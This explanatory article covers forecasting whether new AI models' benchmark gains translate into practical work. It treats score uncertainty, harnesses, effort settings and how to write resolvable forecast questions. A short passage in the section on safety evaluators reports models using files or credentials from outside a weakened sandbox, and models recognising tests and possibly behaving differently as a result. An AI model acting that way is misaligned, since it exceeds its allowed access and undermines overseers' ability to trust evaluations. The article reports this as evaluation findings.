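# Forecasting Whether a New AI Model's Test Scores Will Carry Over to Practical Work

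## What a model launch reports and what it means for a gain to carry over

When a company releases a new AI model, it publishes test scores, which almost always beat those of earlier models. Buyers, employers and governments then have to guess whether the model will help people do better work, or more of it. Few people outside the company have tried the model on launch day, so any answer is a forecast. A gain on the announced tests carries over when there is a matching gain in practical work. A forecaster tries to say how probable that is, which earlier models support the estimate, and what later evidence would show whether the gain carried over.

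The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People use them to compare models. The models are mostly frontier models, the most capable general models available at a given time. Developers now release new ones every few weeks.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together on 9 November 2026. The two share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to the public, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

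The launch centres on a table in Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives results on fourteen tests for the new model, its predecessor Fable 5.1, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and two rivals, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Eight of the fourteen are below. Figures are percentages except in the Elo row, where a model's rating rises when a judge prefers its work to another model's.

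| Test | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1 | 32.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4 | 31.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6 | 52.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 89.3 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
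| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work), rubric | 66.1 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 61.8 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, Elo | 1785 | 1669 | 1800 | 1569 | 1611 |
| Remote Labor Index (knowledge work) | 41.3 | 17.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 74.2 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 57.2 | – |

The size of the gain depends on which model is used for comparison. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scores 16.7 points above Fable 5.1 but only 3.6 above Opus 5.5. On AutomationBench, it gains 20 points on its predecessor but still trails Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic also chose which tests to include in the table. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists several omitted tests with little or no gain, such as ProgramBench, where Fable 5.2 scored 85.6% against 91.2% for Opus 5.5.

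Anthropic accompanies the table with accounts of its own testing. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with three examples: three working electronic devices, solutions to two problems in black hole physics, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, produced in 30 hours. When one engineer asked the model for a prototype operating system, more than 1,000 copies of the model worked around the clock for eight days and produced one that boots on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Such results show what the model can do with very large resources, but they are poor evidence of how often an ordinary user will see a difference.

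Other internal tests do produce rates. In one, Anthropic collected 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published and counted how many each model could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Customer testimonials come closer to practical work, but they are harder to weigh, partly because the developer chooses which customers to quote. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1 in scans of the Firefox browser, although each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. His statement is better than most because he names a real job and compares the model with an earlier one. At the launch of Fable 5 in June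 2026, Anthropic relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had taken a day to finish a change across 50 million lines of code, which would have taken a whole team more than two months. The two months are an estimate, because nobody did that job by hand.

Developers charge by the token, a small chunk of text. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens the user sends and $40 per million the model writes, a fifth less than Fable 5.1. A task can still cost more at a lower price per token. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, paid $13.04 per task to run Fable 5.1 on its standard set of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a cost of $26.54 per task for the new model on a slightly revised version of that set, and a running time of 44 minutes.

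### Reading a score

Published scores depend on more than the model's ability, and a reader needs to know five terms to interpret them: benchmark, harness, effort setting, index and confidence interval.

What counts as success depends on the benchmark. FrontierCode 2.0, from the software company Cognition, has 132 tasks in real open-source projects. Its grades depend on whether a maintainer, who helps decide what enters a project, would accept the model's change. According to Artificial Analysis, an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero, however good the rest of it is. Another coding benchmark might only test whether the code works.

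The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, during a test or in a product. It can matter as much as a new generation of model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness and 97.7% in the one its developer provided, according to Mowshowitz. A buyer who connects the model to a company's own tools is using a third harness, and nobody has measured how the model scores in it.

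The effort setting controls how much computation the model may use on an answer. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on Artificial Analysis's main index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, where each task costs about ten times as much. More effort usually helps, but not always. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* describes two tests on which an earlier model, Opus 5, did slightly worse at "max" than one setting below it. One of FrontierCode's developers attributed this kind of drop to Opus 5's tendency at high effort to rewrite code around a small fix, because the grading counts unrequested changes as errors. Most of the scores in Anthropic's table come from each model's highest setting, which few people pay for in daily use.

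An index merges several benchmarks into one scale. Artificial Analysis combines nine, weighting knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally, and Fable 5.2 leads with 65. A single number is convenient but loses a good deal of information. Before Fable 5.2 came out, Jaeho Lee separated the components of another index, from the research institute Epoch AI, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led overall, 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led on the software engineering benchmarks alone, 167 to 164.

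Chance enters as well, because a benchmark is only a sample of the tasks one could set. A confidence interval expresses this: it is a range around a score, calculated so that in 95 out of 100 such samples the range would contain the score the model would get on the whole stock of similar tasks. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, each a plain pass or fail, the usual approximation is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks. When Artificial Analysis ran it in October, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Opus 5.5 scored 59%. The formula gives 52% to 74% for Astra and 47% to 71% for Opus, so a lead of four points says very little about which model would win on 70 fresh tasks. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 in the launch table is 15.9 points, and the margin on that difference is about 15 points either way. (Both models face the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would usually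 narrow the margin somewhat.)

### Four steps from a score to work done

Four steps separate an announced score from any benefit to a user, and one task can illustrate all of them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a benchmark question in which a model must work out how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport from the programme's expenditure reports. Suppose a developer announces a large gain on questions like this.

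Reproduction means that independent runs confirm the gain. An outside tester gives every question, including the Medicaid one, to the new model and an older one, using the same harness and a stated effort setting, and checks whether the margin holds. Testing can start before the model's public release. For example, Anthropic gave early access to its June model to the testers behind Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026).

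Next, the gain has to appear on work-like tests, which are benchmarks whose tasks imitate paid professional work. For example, a model might have to produce an analyst's briefing on transport costs, with a spreadsheet, a chart and two pages of explanation, rather than a single total. Graders would mark the whole package against a checklist.

The person who asked for the work decides whether to accept it. A budget director might use the briefing or send it back, perhaps because it ignores the office's template or doesn't mention that the reporting rules changed halfway through the period. The gain carries over at this step if experts or clients accept more of the new model's work than of the old one's.

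The last step is output, or whether users get more done. For a gain to carry over to this step, the budget office must deliver more briefings in a month, or the same number in fewer hours, counting the time its staff spend writing instructions, checking figures and fixing mistakes.

A gain can carry over at one of these steps but not at the next. With Fable 5.2, the score on the Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of legal work, rose from 6.4% to 7.2%, while scores on coding and science rose by much more. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 scored higher than Opus 5.5 on the rubric (66.1% to 61.2%) but lower on Elo, which is based on a judge's comparisons of the finished documents. However, Fable 5.2 nearly doubled Opus 5.5's score on the Remote Labor Index, which is the strongest evidence in the launch table that the gain reaches beyond coding.

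*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested acceptance by trying six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index. This is better evidence about the models' level than about the gain between them, because a new model can come much closer to the standard than its predecessor and still miss it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a more direct case. Its scores were near the top, but user feedback was mostly negative, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He thinks the model is bad at working out what the user wanted. One commentator's reading of the reactions is thin evidence, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the company had work to do on making the models pleasant to work with.

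The steps apply to any occupation, but the later steps are by far the best documented in software, because anyone can see which changes the maintainers of open-source projects accepted. Budget offices and law firms rarely publish which work they sent back.

### What a forecast has to name

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to an event that will either happen or not by a stated date. Forecasters who say 70% expect about seven in ten of the events they give that number to happen. Showing that their 70% forecasts are wrong takes a long record of outcomes, because a single event can turn out either way.

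"Fable 5.2 is better" is too vague to forecast. It could be true at the reproduction step but false at the output step, so the forecaster has to name a step. It could also be true for only some people, so the forecast needs a user group. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work and keeping Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical jobs, so a physicist and an office manager may get opposite answers to the same question.

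Forecasts of whether a gain will carry over can easily leave out the comparison model, but the answer depends on it. On most of the launch table, Fable 5.1 is much easier to beat than Opus 5.5. The answer may change again if the comparison is with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's figures, reported by IBTimes UK, put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. A forecaster could, for example, estimate the probability that in the three months after release, maintainers of a listed set of open-source projects will accept a larger share of the changes contributors made with Fable 5.2 than of those made with Opus 5.5.

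### Who needs the forecast

A buyer who already pays for one model has to decide whether to switch. Price and how often clients accept the work matter most, because the buyer pays twice for work that comes back for repair. Employers have to decide on staffing, training and deadlines, and only output matters for those decisions. A model whose work clients accept more often may still save no time if staff check every line.

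Policymakers also care about output, but across whole occupations rather than single firms. That evidence arrives last, often after the next model is out, so they have to rely on work-like tests and a forecast of how much of the gain will carry over through the remaining steps.

Safety evaluators need reproduction above all, because they ask whether a model can do a dangerous thing at all, at its highest effort and with its safeguards off. Whether a typical customer would notice hardly matters to them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the launch documents, covers separate assessments of biological threats, cyberattack and autonomy. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the evaluation group METR all tested the model before release. Safety evaluators also face the problem of carry-over, since a model may behave differently in tests than in real use. Anthropic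 ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and the model used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of them, against 39% for Mythos 5. But Help Net Security reports that the new models voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Part of the fall from 39% may come from the model recognising the tests and changing its behaviour in response.

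## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

Turning a launch claim into a forecast requires resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance that decide how the question came out. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that builds AI forecasters, uses the example of whether the driverless taxi company Waymo will expand to London. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those may come months apart. The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2" is just as ambiguous.

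Metaculus is a platform where the public writes and answers forecast questions. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends a test devised by Phil Tetlock, which is that someone who could see the future should be able to say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, and Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrow questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings. A launch claim can be split into narrow questions in the same way, using the four steps from score to work done.

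### Seven choices

A forecast question first has to specify which step between test scores and practical work it covers. Reproduction is quick and easy to settle because outside testers often publish within weeks. Output matters more to employers, but measuring it takes months and usually requires their own staff. When the step that matters is impractical to measure, the question can use an earlier one as a proxy. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* accepts such a proxy if it gives substantial information about the thing one cares about, as press reports do about who won an election. A work-like test is a much looser proxy for output than press reports are for election results.

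The next choice is which users and tasks the question covers. Public data is easier to find for a broad group, but a broad average can hide how well a model does the job a buyer has in mind. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a benchmark with 122 public tasks, including 19 in business and finance, 19 in computing and mathematics, and only two in law, so a law firm would learn little from the overall score. A narrow question fits the firm better, though the firm will probably have to collect the data itself.

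A buyer should compare the new model with the one they would otherwise use, while someone tracking a developer's progress should compare it with the new model's predecessor. The question should also specify the effort setting and harness. For example, Fable 5.2 leads Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index at maximum effort, but Mowshowitz notes that the two tie at 62 one setting lower, at "xhigh".

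Which model ranks higher can depend on the outcome measure. Agents' Last Exam has two measures. The pass rate is the share of tasks a model completes in full, and the score averages the results with partial credit. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Opus 5.5 has a higher pass rate than GPT-6 Astra (43.4% to 42.6%) but a lower score (71.6% to 73.1%). The score captures small improvements, while the pass rate is closer to what a client wants, which is a finished job.

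For a buyer, the natural threshold for a forecast question is the smallest gain that would change their decision. Counting any gain is simpler, but luck alone can produce a lead of a point. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, ran some models three times on the same tasks, and the standard deviation of the scores was mostly between one and three points. Using the announced gain as the threshold tests the developer's exact claim, but then a shortfall of a tenth of a point counts as failure.

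New models appear every few weeks, so a question with a distant deadline may settle a comparison nobody cares about any more, while an early deadline may pass before anyone has published results. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 forecast questions and later checked the outcomes. When a large institution had announced a plan, questions about whether it would follow through within three months almost always resolved No. Testers who rely on human graders may also be slow. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires an absolute date, because the meaning of "within three months" depends on when someone reads it.

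Finally, someone has to decide the outcome. *Systematizing Epistemics* says a question writer can either set out all the details in advance or state the principles and set up a procedure for settling the details later. Detailed rules make forecasts comparable, but no one can foresee every case. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal products for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant", and the dispute went to an arbiter. The safest course is to write detailed rules and name an arbiter at the start, preferably one with no stake in the answer. Settling the question should also be quick. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, and Bosse and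 colleagues' human checker needed 13 minutes on average, with AI help.

### Four questions from one claim

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported a partial-credit score for Astra on Agents' Last Exam that was 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2's. The comparison was uneven, since Astra ran at xhigh effort on all 122 tasks and Fable ran at maximum effort with nine tasks left out, according to IBTimes UK. The criteria below assume they are written in early December 2026.

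**Reproduction.** *Will GPT-6.2 Astra lead Claude Fable 5.2 by at least 3 points on Agents' Last Exam v1.1 in independent runs published by February 28, 2027?*

- The measure is the "Score" column of Snorkel AI's v1.1 leaderboard at 23:59 UTC on that date.
- Astra's entry is the one at xhigh effort in OpenAI's Codex harness, or at max if there is none at xhigh. Fable's is the one at max in Anthropic's Claude Code. If a model has several such entries, the arbiter averages them.
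- Runs by OpenAI or Anthropic don't count. If the leaderboard doesn't name who ran an entry, the arbiter asks Snorkel AI and excludes the entry if no answer comes.
- Each score must cover at least 110 of the 122 tasks.
- If the leaderboard lacks either model, results from the benchmark's team at Berkeley replace it on the same terms. If those are missing too, the arbiter annuls the question and nobody's forecast counts.

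The threshold of 3 points is a little over half the claimed lead and as large as most of the run-to-run variation. The last rule matters because Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists neither model yet. Counting a missing result as No would guarantee an answer, but the probability would then depend on whether testers publish a result as well as on how good Astra is. Whether they publish one could be a separate question.

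**Work-like tests.** Agents' Last Exam already imitates professional work, so the second question needs a different test. The Remote Labor Index is a good choice because its 240 projects come from paid freelance work and people grade the results.

*Will GPT-6.2 Astra have a higher automation rate than Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index by April 30, 2027?*

- The automation rate is the share of projects on which human graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.
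- The source is the leaderboard that the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs publish, as it stands at 23:59 UTC on that date. Each model's highest entry counts, and a tie means No.
- If the leaderboard has no entry for Fable 5.2, the arbiter uses the 41.3% in Anthropic's launch table.
- Scores from AI judges don't count.
- If graders have not assessed every project, the arbiter works out the answer twice, first counting the missing projects as failures and then as successes. If the two answers differ, or if Astra has no entry, the arbiter annuls the question.

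The rule about AI judges exists because the index's makers tried replacing their graders with AI, and the AI judge's figure for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high, according to The Decoder.

**Acceptance.** Clients rarely publish which work they accept, so the forecaster needs an organisation willing to count what it accepts. For software, the forecaster could instead use the share of proposed code changes that maintainers accept, but computing and mathematics together make up less than a sixth of the tasks in this benchmark. Suppose the state budget office from the earlier example agrees to a trial.

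*Will the budget director accept at least 5 more of 100 drafts from GPT-6.2 Astra than from Claude Fable 5.2 by March 26, 2027?*

- From January 11, staff send the next 100 briefing requests to both models, with the same instructions and files, at the effort setting the office would pay for in normal use.
- The director marks each draft without knowing which model wrote it. "Accept" means she would pass it on after correcting nothing but spelling and layout.
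- A colleague from another department keeps the key to which model wrote which draft and opens it after the last mark.
- If a developer withdraws either model, or changes the version behind its name, the trial stops. The arbiter annuls the question if fewer than 50 requests are complete. Otherwise, the lead must be at least 5% of the completed requests.

**Output.** *Will staff spend at least 10% less time per accepted briefing with GPT-6.2 Astra than with Claude Fable 5.2 between April 5 and June 30, 2027?*

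- For each new request a coin toss decides which model the staff use.
- They log all the time they spend on it until the director accepts the briefing, including writing instructions, checking figures and making repairs. If they give up on the model and write the briefing by hand, those hours count against the model.
- The same colleague compares the average time per accepted briefing. Requests still open on June 30 don't count.
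- The arbiter annuls the question if either model has fewer than 40 accepted briefings, whether because requests were scarce or because a developer withdrew or changed a model.

Unlike in the acceptance trial, the two models can't work on the same request here, because staff who have already produced a briefing will produce it faster the second time. The office chose the 10% threshold because it reasoned that a smaller saving wouldn't change how many people it hires.

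### Faults and repairs

A question may be perfectly clear and still have no answer, because nobody measures the thing it is about. *Will GPT-6.2 Astra make financial analysts 20% more productive than Claude Fable 5.2 by March 2027?* is one of these. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert settle 100 of their questions by hand, three had to be annulled, all because data was missing. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and in the other two the named sources did not publish the figure. They estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, against a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The repair is to start from a measurement that somebody has committed to making: *In the trial at firm X from January 11 to March 26, 2027, will analysts log at least 10% fewer hours per finished valuation workbook with Astra than with Fable?*

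A ceiling can make the answer a foregone conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% on ExploitBench, so *Will GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench?* can only come out No. Sometimes a different harness restores the room for improvement. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's headline figure for GPT-6 Astra was 99.9%, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% in the standard harness. A better question is therefore: *Will ARC Prize report a score for GPT-6.2 Astra at least 10 points above GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, in the standard harness at max effort, by January 31, 2027?*

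A finer measure can help too. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) re-scored published runs on eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, which is unrelated to Agents' Last Exam, contest scores separate the top ten agents, but all ten tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. Agents can also tie at the bottom of the scale. In Sun and colleagues' tests, most agents passed none of the hardest tasks in Agents' Last Exam, so a question comparing their pass rates on those tasks would have ended in a tie at zero.

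Sources change or disappear. Consider a question written at the launch of GPT-6 Astra: *Will Claude Fable 5.1 be ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index two weeks from now?* According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Fable led 66 to 61 at that point. Four days later a new version of the index made it 57 to 55, and three days after that another version made it 53 each. The models had stayed the same; Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists fourteen retired tests, including an older version of FrontierCode. A source can also stop altogether. The Online Labour Index, which tracked freelance job postings across platforms, stopped collecting data in September 2024 because it lost access, as Online Labour Observatory's *Decoding the Online Labour Index (2016–2024)* explains. The repaired question names the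 version and a fallback: *On version 4.1.1 of the index, will Fable 5.1 be ahead of GPT-6 Astra on September 17, 2026, or, if Artificial Analysis has dropped that version, in the last results it published for it?*

The answer to *Will a study find that clients accept significantly more of Astra's work than of Fable's?* depends heavily on the size of the study. Suppose clients would accept 60% of Fable's drafts and 65% of Astra's. In a study with 100 separate drafts from each model, the observed gap would have to be about 13 points to reach the usual 5% significance level, so the study would not detect this real improvement roughly eight times in nine. The forecaster would mostly be predicting the sample size. A better question is *Will the study's estimate of the difference be at least 5 percentage points, whatever its margin of error?* Chance can still push the estimate in either direction,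 but the forecaster can allow for that in the probability.

A question should also allow for a model being withheld or withdrawn. OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That would have made it unclear how to settle *Will GPT-6.1 Astra lead Agents' Last Exam by December 31, 2026?* The question can instead be made conditional on release: *If OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Astra to paying customers by October 31, 2026, will it have the highest score on the v1.1 leaderboard on December 31, 2026?* If the release doesn't happen, the arbiter annuls the question. A model can also become unavailable during testing. The Remote Labor Index's graders had assessed Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to it. Its success rate was 16.1% on those projects and would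 have been 14.6% if it had failed all the missing ones. Either figure would have been the highest to date, so a question about first place could still have been settled, but a question about passing 15% could not.

### A probability or a distribution

All four worked questions have yes-or-no answers. This format is easy to explain and score, and it suits decisions with a real threshold, such as when an office will switch models only if doing so saves 10% of staff time. It works badly when the threshold is arbitrary or readers have different thresholds. In those cases, the forecaster can give a probability distribution over the possible sizes of the gain.

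As an illustration, suppose someone forecasts Astra's lead over Fable in the reproduction question. They think a lead of 2 points is most likely, with a one-in-ten chance that it is below −3 and a one-in-ten chance that it is above 7. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, its standard deviation is about 3.9 points. Then Astra has about a 70% chance of leading at all, a 40% chance of leading by at least 3 points, and an 18% chance of leading by at least the announced 5.5 points. Readers can use the same distribution to work out the chance for any other threshold.

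Distributions are also more informative when a yes-or-no probability would be close to 0% or 100%. GPT-6 Astra scored about half of Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Most forecasters would probably give GPT-6.2 Astra a low chance of overtaking Fable there, whether they expected it to reach 22% or 38%. That difference matters a lot to a company considering the cheaper model, and a distribution over GPT-6.2 Astra's automation rate would show it.

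Metaculus advises writers of questions that ask for a distribution to choose a range just wide enough that the true value is very unlikely to fall outside it, and to leave the ends open if there is even a small chance that it will. For the lead on Agents' Last Exam, a range of −10 to +15 points with both ends open would work. The rules for source, version, date and withdrawal are the same as for a yes-or-no question, because both need a published figure to settle them.

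## Checking whether the announced gain is real

Outside testers often need weeks to confirm a launch score. A forecaster who can't wait can look at how the developer arrived at it. Chance may have produced part of the gain. The developer may also have tested the new and old models under different conditions, on faulty tasks, or on tasks whose answers a model had already seen. All of these have happened at recent launches. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is a good first case. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models make changes to real software projects, it passed 80.0% of the tasks, compared with 69.2% for the older Opus 4.8. R&D World (2026) took both figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

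### Chance

A pass-or-fail score *p* on *n* tasks has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If two scores vary independently, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. The square root of that sum is the standard error of the difference, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks. The variance of Fable 5's score is 0.800 × 0.200 / 731, or 0.000219, and the variance of Opus 4.8's score is 0.692 × 0.308 / 731, or 0.000292. The square root of their sum is 0.0226, or 2.26 points, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 2.26, or about 4.4 points. The gain of 10.8 points therefore has a 95% interval of about 6.4 to 15.2 points. Chance could account for a few points of the gain but not all of it.

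The interval is probably too wide, because both models attempted the same tasks and only the tasks on which they differed affect the gain. If *b* is the share of tasks that Fable passed and Opus failed, and *c* is the share that Opus passed and Fable failed, the gain is *b* − *c* and its variance is (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*. If *c* were 5%, *b* would be 15.8%, and the interval would narrow to between 7.6 and 14.0 points. Launch tables give only the totals, so a forecaster usually has to use the wider interval.

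A model can also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Anthropic averaged its scores over five trials, according to Digital Applied (2026), which removes much of that variation. Averaging doesn't remove the variation that comes from the choice of tasks, since a different set of 731 tasks would have given somewhat different scores no matter how many trials Anthropic ran.

The margin depends mostly on the number of tasks. The figures below are for two models that each score about 75% on tasks graded pass or fail.

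| Benchmark | Tasks | Margin on a difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 14.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 | 10.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 8.5 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 7.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 4.4 |

OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, which is half the margin of error in the table. Partial credit narrows that margin because scores between zero and full marks vary less than passes and failures. Comparing the two models task by task would narrow it too. Luck could still explain a good part of the lead.

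Some testers publish a margin of error for each model's score. The margin on the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Mercor tested Fable 5 on its coding benchmark, APEX-SWE, before the model's release. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports 65.5% ± 6.2 for Fable 5 and 45.3% ± 6.3 for Opus 4.8. If those are 95% margins, the margin on the difference is 8.8 points, and the 95% range for the gain is about 11 to 29 points.

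### Different models under one name

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which most rivals scored about 2%. The following April, Epoch AI, which built and runs the benchmark, measured about 10% for the released version of o3. Crouse (2025) explains in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model and that Epoch had changed the set of problems in the meantime. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since on 300 problems it would rarely produce a difference of more than six percentage points.

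OpenAI may also have given the model far more resources than its customers could. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch said that the o3 and o3-mini announcements each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch did not know how OpenAI had reached the higher scores, which could have involved extreme computation, tools or a majority vote over many attempts, but was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. o3's announced score was about 23 points above its rivals' 2%. After release, it scored about 8 points above them, so the gain was real but about a third as large as announced.

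Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 had a similar problem. Meta announced a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That rating put it in second place, but Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked around thirtieth. Voters reward an agreeable style, so a developer can raise this kind of score without making the model much more capable.

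Like the 5.2 pair, Anthropic's two June models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, differ only in their safeguards, which affect the scores. When the safeguards block a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Digital Applied, this happened in 20.9% of Fable's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. On version 2.1 of that test, the restricted Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, the public Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. The gain over Opus 4.8 was 5.3 points for the few organisations with access to Mythos and 1.6 points for everyone else. The names are also easy to confuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives Mythos 5's SWE-Bench Pro score of 80.3% as Fable 5's, and Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures in its system card two days after the launch.

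Independent testers have scored these substitutions differently. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis found them on about 8% of the tasks in its index and counted the substitute's answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another testing firm, published two sets of scores, one with the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Buyers will get the substitute's answers too, so the first set is the better guide for them.

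OpenAI's comparison on Agents' Last Exam used a third method, leaving out the nine tasks on which a substitute model replaced Fable 5.2. This omission could have raised or lowered Fable's score. Suppose Fable scored 73% on its 113 tasks and Astra 78.5% on all 122, which gives the announced lead of 5.5 points. If Fable had scored zero on the missing nine, its average would be 67.6% and Astra's lead would be 10.9 points. If it had scored full marks on them, its average would be 75.0% and the lead would be 3.5 points. Fable also ran at a higher effort setting than Astra, which probably favoured Fable, so it is no reason to discount Astra's lead.

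### Different harnesses

A gain may also depend on the harness. Epoch AI found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

A change of harness can also reverse a ranking. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness, but Astra leads by about two points in the harnesses that the developers supplied. The harness also affects how much the effort setting matters. In ARC Prize's results, Astra's scores in the standard harness range from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, while in OpenAI's harness it scores between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

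OpenAI defends the use of its own harness. After its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same games in July 2026, the company found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to keep working out each game from scratch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old messages instead of dropping them, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth of the output tokens. Both settings are on in OpenAI's products, so its harness is arguably closer to what its customers use.

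ARC Prize wants the same minimal harness for every developer so that differences in score come from the models. Live Science reports that many researchers also object to OpenAI's harness because rival developers cannot use it. Which harness is more useful depends on the forecast. The developer's harness is the better guide to results for people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding product, but a company that plans to connect several models to its own software would learn more from the standard one. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both.

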